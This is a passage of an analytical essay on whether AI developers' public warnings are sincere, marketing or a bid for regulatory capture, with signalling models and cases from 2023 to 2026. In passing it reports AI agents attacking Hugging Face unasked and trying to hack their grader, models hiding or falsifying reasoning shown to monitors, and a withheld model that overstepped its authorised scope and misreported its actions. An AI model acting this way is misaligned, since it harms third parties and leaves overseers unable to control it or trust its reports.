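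Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, agreed that developers believe their technology could cause extinction. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

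Both still worked for a company that was weeks away from a share sale, which makes them less independent than Coxon. A critic can say that talk of extinction still makes the product sound powerful. But in Kherroubi Garcia's version of the advertising view, a developer wants people to think only it can handle what it has built. An admission by the company's head of alignment science that it has no plan fits poorly with that aim.

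Open dissent is not always risky. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), a series of posts on LessWrong, noted that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders but no chief executives. OpenAI's account shared the letter, so its staff can't have expected signing it to cause them much trouble.

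Earlier departures are also mixed evidence. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 after, in his words, "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time", and then joined Anthropic, a competitor. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left in 2025. The American Bazaar reports that he complained internally about the company's growing reluctance to publish research critical of AI use. If so, OpenAI was playing down some unwelcome findings while warning about others, which fits the advertising view better than complete candour.

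Anonymous sources get no public credit for what they say. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", at which point many existing safety methods would fail. Sources also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors.

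Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't examine their motives, or tell how many of them work at the companies or how common their opinion is there. The story's headline, about models "too powerful to ever release", might have been good publicity for the companies. But the sources also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. That seems to conflict with Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority. Perhaps senior researchers worry more than junior ones while executives worry less than either, or perhaps the executives worry and their staff don't see it.

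Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that staff were afraid.

### Warnings that follow from a written threshold

Some warnings depend less on anyone's state of mind because they follow from a safety threshold the developer set beforehand. The developer tests each new model against the threshold, usually after removing the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and applies extra safeguards if the results require them.

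Anthropic published its first policy of this sort, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorts safeguards into numbered levels. By the time Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the policy required Level 3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

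In one small trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025 with Level 3 safeguards. It had not determined that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for these safeguards, but it could not rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. The safeguards included filters that block help with such weapons and more than 100 security controls, some meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, with Level 2 safeguards.

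This is good but limited evidence for the sincere view. Anthropic committed to the rule before it knew which model would trigger it, and it issued no such warning about Sonnet 4, even though one might have helped to advertise that model. But someone still had to judge what counted as ruling the danger out. Outsiders can also learn little from the warning about whether Opus 4 was dangerous, because a policy of adding safeguards whenever a developer is unsure will produce false alarms by design.

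The policy's weakness is that the company can rewrite it. About a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft of the weights by employees who already had access to systems that process them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, criticised Anthropic on LessWrong for loosening the requirement just as it was about to apply. In February 2026, according to *Time*, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to hold back models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

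Anthropic can easily amend a threshold in its policy to avoid breaking it, which weakens the policy as a constraint on the company. A defender can fairly answer that Anthropic published its revisions, that a first attempt at such a policy was bound to contain mistakes, and that a company wanting complete freedom would never have written one. These points defend the people who wrote the policy but don't make it more binding. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who shares many of the company's concerns, credits it with bold stands taken at substantial sacrifice and also calls some of its other actions "deeply disappointing". A company can behave like this without anyone in it lying, if its employees disagree about what safety requires.

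### Amodei's case for slowing down

The weekend after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the fullest recent statement of the developers' fears. It begins with the benefits of AI, which Amodei believes could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues that not building AI would forgo such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He notes that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

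Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down now. The first is that AI has become much better at building the next generation of AI. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026, and that progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked for the attack, which had nothing to do with the agents' task. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

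He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking compliance.

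None of this means halting training. Amodei says he did not support a slowdown in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay departed from Amodei's position in January 2026, when he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. People do revise sincere opinions when the facts change, and both of his reasons refer to events after January. But Anthropic's competitive position had changed too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that by September the company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and Amodei writes that coordinated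 pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Even so, Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says, and doubts only how much the concern counts against commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Thompson (2026), a technology business analyst, reaches a similar conclusion in *Frontier Overhangs* from nearly opposite politics. He rejects the case for a slowdown and objects to the philosophy behind it, but believes that concern about safety motivated the proposal. He adds that a slowdown would also ease several business problems that rapid model improvement creates for the leading developers. Neither critic can know what Amodei believes, but neither wishes to flatter him, and both find his conduct easier to explain by a convenient belief than by a lie.

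The usual reply to Karpf is that a frightened person might keep building if stopping would only let someone less careful take the lead. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as reasoning this way, and Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its competitors verifiably did the same. The reasoning is coherent, but it makes sincerity hard to test, because someone who didn't believe in the danger would also keep building.

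### Beliefs that pay

People can come to believe what suits them without noticing. In an experiment published in 1995 by the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of participants took the two sides of a lawsuit over a road accident. Both read the same case file and earned a bonus for accurately guessing what a judge would award. Those playing the injured party guessed much higher than those playing the defendant. The gap was far smaller when participants learned their roles only after reading the file, which suggests that self-interest had affected how they interpreted the evidence.

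Thinking that AI might kill everyone is not obviously comfortable or profitable for someone who builds it. It is more useful for them to believe that AI is dangerous and that the world is therefore better off if their own company builds it first. Bias is more likely in the belief about who should build AI first than in the belief that it is dangerous. Coxon told Axios that staff sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead. Amodei writes in the second part of his essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is the most expensive conclusion for a chief executive to reach.

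Investors could produce a similar pattern even if every founder spoke sincerely and no individual's judgement were biased. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 would-be founders believe AI will soon be immensely powerful and dangerous, and 80 expect something more ordinary. If investors find the first story more exciting, they might fund 10 of the 20 believers but only 4 of the other 80. Believers would then make up 71% of the funded founders, although they were only 20% of the original group.

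Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, so agreement among its staff partly reflects who applied. This makes Anthropic's survey *The AI expectations gap* harder to interpret. The company published it in October 2026, the same month as its prospectus. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

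The survey suggests that employees believe the company's claims about where the technology is heading. If they regarded those claims as sales talk, their answers would presumably have been closer to the public's, unless they were careful about what they told their employer. The gap has at least two explanations. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to work at Anthropic, and people who work there see unreleased models. The second explanation gained some support in November, when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. But the survey question was about ability, and someone could expect AI to make great discoveries without expecting it to be dangerous.

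Counting worried employees is a poor way to estimate the risk, because selection affects which beliefs founders and staff hold. Their beliefs may still be true, just as vulcanologists can be right about volcanoes even though they probably found them interesting before entering the field. Legg's thesis is less open to the objection about selection because he wrote it before anyone had selected him for funding. The opinions of researchers outside the leading companies are also less open to it.

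### From sincerity to accuracy

Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Nolan calls this close to Hubinger's estimate, but Hubinger was talking about the next ten years and the survey question set no time limit, which makes Hubinger's claim considerably more alarming. The survey shows that the fear is not confined to people who sell AI models. It is weak evidence about the danger itself, because such estimates can't be checked against a record of past cases.

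Sincere people also disagree, so some of them must be wrong. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland and colleagues think this would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If they are right, Amodei's warnings are too mild, as one might expect of someone whose company depends on a solution being within reach.

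The resignations, the early texts and the staff survey are mainly evidence of what people believe. Judging whether the warnings are accurate requires evidence of what the models do. The Opus 4 trial measured an effect on people's plans, but a better plan on paper is much less than a working weapon. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence because it happened outside a test environment, to a company that had not agreed to take part. It shows that AI agents can do harm that nobody requested, but not that they could do it on the scale Amodei fears.

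His forecast about the internet is unusual among these warnings because it gives dates, March to September 2027. A takeover of that kind would confirm it, but the absence of one, like the lack of reported harm from GPT-2, would not show that he was wrong.

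## The view that warnings are meant to shape regulation

Alongside the forecast in his essay, Amodei asked for agreed limits on AI development and for help from governments. Some critics think such requests are the main reason for the warnings. In their view, a frightened government will write rules that a rich developer can follow easily and its smaller rivals can't. They accuse the developers of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to serve its own interest.

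### Who makes the accusation

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, made an early version of the charge in October 2023, five months after the heads of three leading developers signed the statement on extinction. He told *The Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, so they were spreading fear of human extinction. The same month, LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of attempting regulatory capture. If they succeeded, he wrote, a few companies would control AI. LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving its models away and had a lot to lose from rules against doing so.

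In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in a post quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. By August 2026 he had left his White House role and was attacking the idea of a federal agency that approves models, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the state offices that license American drivers. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he expected long queues of models awaiting approval. Sacks thought AI was "too powerful to centralize", so he considered regulatory capture dangerous as well as unfair to start-ups.

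Vice President JD Vance has been less specific. In Paris in February 2025, he suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. On 14 September 2026, just after Amodei's essay appeared, he told reporters that it felt "a little bit weird" to see so many AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and compared their requests to a Trojan horse. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he did not name any company or explain what the companies would gain.

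Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai make a more detailed case in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI might be able to design its own successors within two years. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries acted together and could check on one another. The researchers point out that Anthropic had filed confidential papers for its share sale three days before the report and released two new models five days after it. They place the report in a longer campaign that includes regular bulletins on cyber threats, a research institute and a Washington office. In their view, the whole campaign conveys that the dangers are getting closer and that Anthropic is well placed to reduce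 them. They also cite analysts who thought a pause would raise barriers to newcomers and prolong Anthropic's lead.

The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic raises money so often that it will seldom publish anything far from a financing. It had also completed a $65 billion funding round a week before the filing. The effect on competition is also less obvious than the analysts suggest. A pause would protect the leading developers only if it also stopped those behind them, who could otherwise catch up.

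### How a safety rule can hurt small rivals

Suppose a rule costs every developer, large or small, $5 million a year in lawyers, testing and paperwork. A company with revenue of $5 billion spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 10%. If the start-up was making a profit of $3 million, it now loses $2 million a year and closes. Customers who were paying it $20 million move to the large company, which keeps 40% of the extra revenue, or $8 million, as profit. After paying its own $5 million in compliance costs, the large company is $3 million better off, even if the rule has made nobody safer.

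If the rule exempts the start-up, this gain disappears, because the start-up stays open and the large company is still $5 million poorer. But the large company might still support the rule because of competitors its own size. Suppose it was already spending $4 million a year on the required work, and an equally large but less careful competitor was spending nothing. The rule then costs the company another $1 million and the competitor $5 million. A developer that wants to be careful without losing business has a good reason to support such a rule, and so does one that only wants to burden a competitor.

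Kahn accepts that large companies find compliance easier but doubts that this matters much. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow many rules. The comparison works better for reporting rules than for the agency Sacks fears, because a developer might need a permit for every model, while a restaurant doesn't need a new one for every dish. A delay would also hurt a start-up with one product and little cash more than it would hurt a large company.

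### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known account of such alliances is "Bootleggers and Baptists", a 1983 essay that the economist Bruce Yandle published while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Yandle's example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't need to like or even talk to each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it.

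*'I am the Hoax Buster'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump asked in September 2026 when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Yandle would answer that "bootleggers", his term for those who profit from a regulation, ask for rules that bankrupt others. In 2009, for example, Philip Morris and public-health groups both supported a law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder to win customers from Philip Morris's Marlboro, the leading brand.

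A rule can be good even if a bootlegger supports it. The public-health groups were right that cigarettes kill people, whatever Philip Morris wanted. A company can also be both bootlegger and Baptist, with staff who fear the technology and a finance department that likes the rule. Exemptions for small developers are a useful test of a company's motives, because a pure bootlegger, unlike a Baptist, would lose interest in a rule that no longer hampered its competitors.

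### Which rules the companies supported

Most of the evidence for this view comes from California. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have imposed detailed safety duties on developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

| Bill or proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Smaller developers |
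|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Critical, then mildly favourable after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Covered only if they trained very expensive models |
| SB 53 (2025) | Supported | Opposed | Belonged to a trade group that wanted changes | Opposed | Exempt from most duties |
| Federal rules (proposals by mid-July 2026) | An agency that can block releases | A national framework that overrides state laws | A standards body funded by the industry | No detailed proposal | Outside the rules unless they build the most advanced models |

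Google, OpenAI and Meta all "inveighed against" California's SB 1047, according to Pluribus News, while saying that they supported reasonable regulation. Government Technology lists Meta and OpenAI among the largest and most vocal opponents of SB 53, another California bill. This opposition counts against the view that large developers in general use fear to obtain strict rules. OpenAI's record fits neither the capture view nor the sincere view well, because Altman had warned of catastrophe for a decade and his company then opposed modest laws against it. In defense of its sincerity, OpenAI could say that it wanted federal rules instead.

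Anthropic fits the accusation better. According to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025), it is the only major developer to support SB 53, and it also opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws. But the details of SB 53 don't support Sacks's accusation. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report on each new model. A smaller company that trains such a model must publish a short report of basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and tell the state about serious incidents. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's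 model has no duties under these provisions.

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows how legislators weakened the bill to answer its opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the last of these amendments. Its reported revenue in August 2026 was about $65 billion a year, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes.

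Three trade groups, among them the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, then complained that the bill left out small developers. The groups argued that small companies could also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. An expert group that Newsom had appointed shared this concern. Critics attacked Anthropic for supporting rules that would crush small companies, yet the industry's own lobbyists wanted this bill to cover more of them. The lobbyists may have been sincere, or they may have expected a broader bill to attract more opposition.

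Anthropic gained something from SB 53, but probably not much at the expense of start-ups. In its endorsement (Anthropic, 2025), the company said the bill would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did. It feared that without such a law, competition would tempt them to cut back their safety work. This closely matches the example of the two large companies. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* likewise found that the bill asked a handful of powerful companies to publish what most of them already shared, though inconsistently. In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Publishing the plan may have pleased customers who value caution, but the endorsement had also helped to make the company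 an enemy in the White House.

### The companies' reply and the proposals of 2026

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the accusation "perplexing". He said the company agreed with the administration on many issues, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Kahn reports a fuller answer from Amodei, who wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Amodei accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing.

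SB 53 supports this reply on the rule's effects but is weaker evidence about motives, because exemptions also help a company's reputation. Amodei mentioned this in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*: "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition." According to Lawfare, start-ups also dispute that the $500 million exemptions spare them extra burdens. For instance, a large customer might ask every supplier for the documents that the law requires only from the biggest.

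A critic can also object that revenue exemptions stop protecting a start-up just as it becomes a serious competitor to the leaders. By then it can probably afford to write reports, but having to get permission to release a model could still hold it back. Open-source developers have a further problem, whatever their revenue. If a regulator orders a company to withdraw a model, the company can switch off its own service, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Ng and LeCun's argument is strongest on this point. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-source models, but how much room depends on details that legislators have yet to settle.

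The proposals of 2026 therefore support the capture view better than SB 53 does. By July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published plans for outside testing of the most advanced models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would let a federal agency block a release from the first day. Hassabis wanted something like FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, with voluntary reviews that could later become compulsory. Altman preferred an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Axios observes that the three companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder.

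A company can also benefit from a weak rule if it replaces stricter ones. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law is an example, though the company may not have intended this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint described how federal law would override state laws in far more detail than it described the methods for measuring danger or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress passed the detailed parts first, OpenAI would be free of the state laws long before the new federal system worked.

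Some executives had a simpler reason to want rules in 2026. The government had restricted two of Anthropic's models and managed the launch of one of OpenAI's without any settled procedure. *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that executives who had paid for a campaign against regulation were now asking for a formal framework because improvised restrictions were worse. Someone can want predictable rules without fearing AI or hoping to ruin a competitor. The industry's political spending doesn't suggest a united campaign for strict rules either. *Washington wants to scrutinize the AI industry* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the industry planned to spend at least $265 million on the midterm elections through political action committees. Government Technology had earlier reported that the wider technology industry was giving millions of dollars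 to candidates friendly to it.

### One warning, two audiences

A company that warns regulators in public is also speaking to its investors. Investors who take "dangerous" to mean "powerful" may offer more money, while regulators may respond with restrictions. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when a second listener makes a speaker more or less believable.

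In Farrell and Gibbons's model, the speaker knows which of two situations is true, and each audience wants to act on the truth. Let *v*₁ be what the speaker gains by telling the first audience the truth instead of lying in situation 1, and *v*₂ the same for situation 2. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the corresponding gains with the second audience. A negative value means that the speaker does better by lying. In private, the first audience can believe the speaker only if neither *v*₁ nor *v*₂ is negative, and the second only if neither *w*₁ nor *w*₂ is. In public, honesty requires only that neither *v*₁ + *w*₁ nor *v*₂ + *w*₂ is negative. A speaker who would lie to each audience alone may therefore be honest with both together, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. In one of the paper's examples, a firm wants bond-raters to think it is thriving and its union to think it is struggling.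 Neither should believe what the firm says in private, but in public a lie that helps it with one can hurt it as much or more with the other.

Suppose a developer has either a powerful model or an ordinary one, and can call it dangerous or stay silent. If investors believe the warning, it is worth 10 to the developer of a powerful model but only 6 to the developer of an ordinary one, whose investors will eventually be disappointed. If regulators believe it, they impose restrictions that cost either developer the same amount. With these invented figures, restrictions that cost less than 6 leave both developers better off warning, so investors can't infer from a warning that the model is powerful. If the restrictions cost between 6 and 10, only the developer of a powerful model gains by warning, so investors can make that inference.

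| Cost of the regulators' response | Developer of a formidable model | Developer of an ordinary model | What investors learn from a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Warns and gains 8 | Warns and gains 4 | Nothing |
| 8 | Warns and gains 2 | Stays silent, since warning would lose 2 | The model is formidable |
| 12 | Stays silent, since warning would lose 2 | Stays silent, since warning would lose 6 | Nobody warns |
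| −3 (the rules help the company) | Warns and gains 13 | Warns and gains 9 | Nothing |

Developers have no reason to exaggerate once the restrictions cost more than 6, and they stop giving honest warnings once the restrictions cost more than 10. A warning distinguishes the two developers only when the cost is between these figures, as education did in Spence's example. Unlike education, a warning has no cost of its own, and the cost comes entirely from how the second audience reacts. A government that wants truthful warnings can therefore fail by ignoring them or by punishing them too heavily.

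If a company welcomes regulation, as the capture view supposes, the prospect of regulation adds to the reward for exaggerating instead of discouraging it. The capture view is more plausible for warnings about AI in general than for warnings about a particular model. A general warning tends to produce rules for the whole industry, which may burden competitors more than the company that gave it, while a warning about the company's own product invites the government to restrict that product. An announcement that a company is withholding a model should therefore be somewhat more believable than a speech about extinction, unless the company expects regulators to do nothing.

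In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, a costly step for the company. According to Fudan University, Anthropic replied that the ability that worried the government was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This may well have been true. But the reply, which was unlikely to impress investors, is also what one would expect from a company that now had more to lose from alarming regulators than from disappointing investors.

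Real people seem to adjust what they say when there is a second listener. In a laboratory version of the game, Battaglini and Makarov found in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* that adding an audience changed what the speaker communicated, and that more information got through where the theory allows honest talk.

Farrell and Gibbons also describe the opposite effect, which they call subversion. A developer and a safety regulator may both want the regulator to know which models are dangerous, so the developer would tell the truth in private. If investors are listening too, the developer of an ordinary model can impress them by calling it dangerous, so the regulator can no longer rely on the claim. A confidential report avoids this problem because investors don't see it. SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment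 of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and the state keeps these summaries from the public.

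## Whether warnings cost the company anything

A developer loses little by giving regulators a confidential summary, beyond the work of writing it. It can lose far more by holding back a finished model, and people who believe the warnings often point to that sacrifice. But as with Spence's job applicants, the size of the loss matters less than the difference between what a truthful developer and a bluffer would lose.

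### The condition for a believable sacrifice

In this invented example, two developers each have a model that would earn 100 if released to everyone. One model is harmless. The other is dangerous, and releasing it would cost its developer an expected 70 in lawsuits, lost customers and the amount its leaders would pay to avoid hurting strangers. Either developer can announce that its model is too dangerous to release, and would gain a reputation worth 50 if the public believed the announcement.

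Withholding costs the truthful developer 30, which is the 100 in revenue it gives up minus the 70 in harm it avoids. The developer gains 50 in reputation, so it ends up 20 better off. The bluffer would give up the full 100 for a reputation worth 50, so it releases its model and says nothing. The public can then safely believe any developer that withholds. This works when *R* − *H* < *B* < *R*, where *R* is the forgone revenue, *H* is the harm a dangerous model would do to its maker, and *B* is the gain from being believed. That gain must be more than the net cost of withholding a dangerous model but less than the cost of withholding a safe one.

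Restricting access to chosen customers can break this condition. If sales to those customers recover 80 of the 100 in revenue, a bluffing developer gives up only 20 to gain a reputation worth 50, so it imitates the truthful one. The truthful developer also gives up 20, but it avoids harm worth 70 if none of its chosen customers misuse the model, so it would restrict access even if nobody believed its warning. Because both developers act the same way, the public can't tell which is truthful, even though one is acting for exactly the reason it gives. With these figures, the announcement stops being informative once restricted sales bring in more than 50.

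| Situation | Net cost to the truthful developer | Cost to the bluffer | Gain from being believed | Who withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the model | 30 | 100 | 50 | Only the truthful developer |
| Restricted access recovers 80 | −50 (it saves money) | 20 | 50 | Both |
| Nobody gets the model, but the harmless one would have earned only 40 | 30 | 40 | 50 | Both |
| Nobody gets the model, but its maker would bear only 10 of the harm | 90 | 100 | 50 | Neither |
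| Restricted access recovers 80, and a reputation for caution is worth little | −50 (it saves money) | 20 | 10 | Only the truthful developer |

A developer can save money by withholding a model that few people would have bought, so a developer with a disappointing product is the most likely to pretend it is dangerous. Even a small sacrifice can be convincing if the developer has little to gain by making it.

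No developer publishes these quantities, and developers may never have calculated some of them. The quantities can still be compared roughly from case to case.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023. In their brief for CSET, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner took the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

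No one knows how much revenue that was. ChatGPT attracted an estimated 100 million users in about two months, and Anthropic may have given up a similar start. It may also have given up very little, since a small company would have struggled to serve millions of people, and a chatbot from an unknown developer might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic later became one of the largest AI companies anyway, but its leaders could not have counted on that in 2022.

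The harm in this case was also unusual, because Anthropic mainly worried that a release would make competitors hurry, and no court would have held it liable for that. So *H* consisted almost entirely of harm that Anthropic's leaders cared about for their own reasons. The delay is therefore evidence about their priorities, but only weak evidence about whether the model was dangerous.

Anthropic's delay in releasing its product is fairly good evidence that its warnings were sincere, because the delay could do little for its reputation. Few people outside the industry had heard of the company, and a company that wants to be known for restraint would normally make sure people are watching. The main alternative explanation is practical. The product may not have been ready, or the company may have lacked the computers and staff to support it.

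Some people who followed Anthropic concluded that it had a policy of staying slightly behind its competitors. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat rival models on most of the common tests, and critics accused it of going back on its word. But delaying an earlier model had not committed Anthropic to anything about later ones.

The CSET brief appeared in October 2023, while Toner was on OpenAI's board. The brief criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety it might have triggered, while praising Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Altman complained to Toner that the brief had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating a leak of users' data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote in an email that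 Futurism quotes from *The New York Times*.

The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* reports that Altman then tried to have Toner removed from the board. Toner later said that he "started lying to other board members" to get her removed, according to Fortune (2024), which received no comment from OpenAI. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, who returned within five days. Toner described a distrust that had built up over years, which the quarrel about the brief brought to a head.

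Altman's email suggests that a reputation for caution mattered to OpenAI, at least while a regulator was examining the company. Very few customers would read the policy brief he was reacting to. But in it a director had criticised her own company, and most chief executives would dislike that whatever the subject.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and how it reported its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*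 (Beaumont, 2026). The model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, which is useful in an agent but makes it more likely to find a way round an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose.

In this warning, the company admitted that its model was defective as well as powerful, which the advertising view does not predict. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car with unreliable brakes and found it peculiar that anyone would debate withholding such a product.

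A warning that a model deceives its users is easier to believe than a warning that it is too good at hacking, because the developer probably gains less from being believed. Customers who hear that OpenAI's newest model deceives its users may also doubt its older ones. As in the last row of the table, even a modest sacrifice can then deter a developer with a sound model from making the claim falsely.

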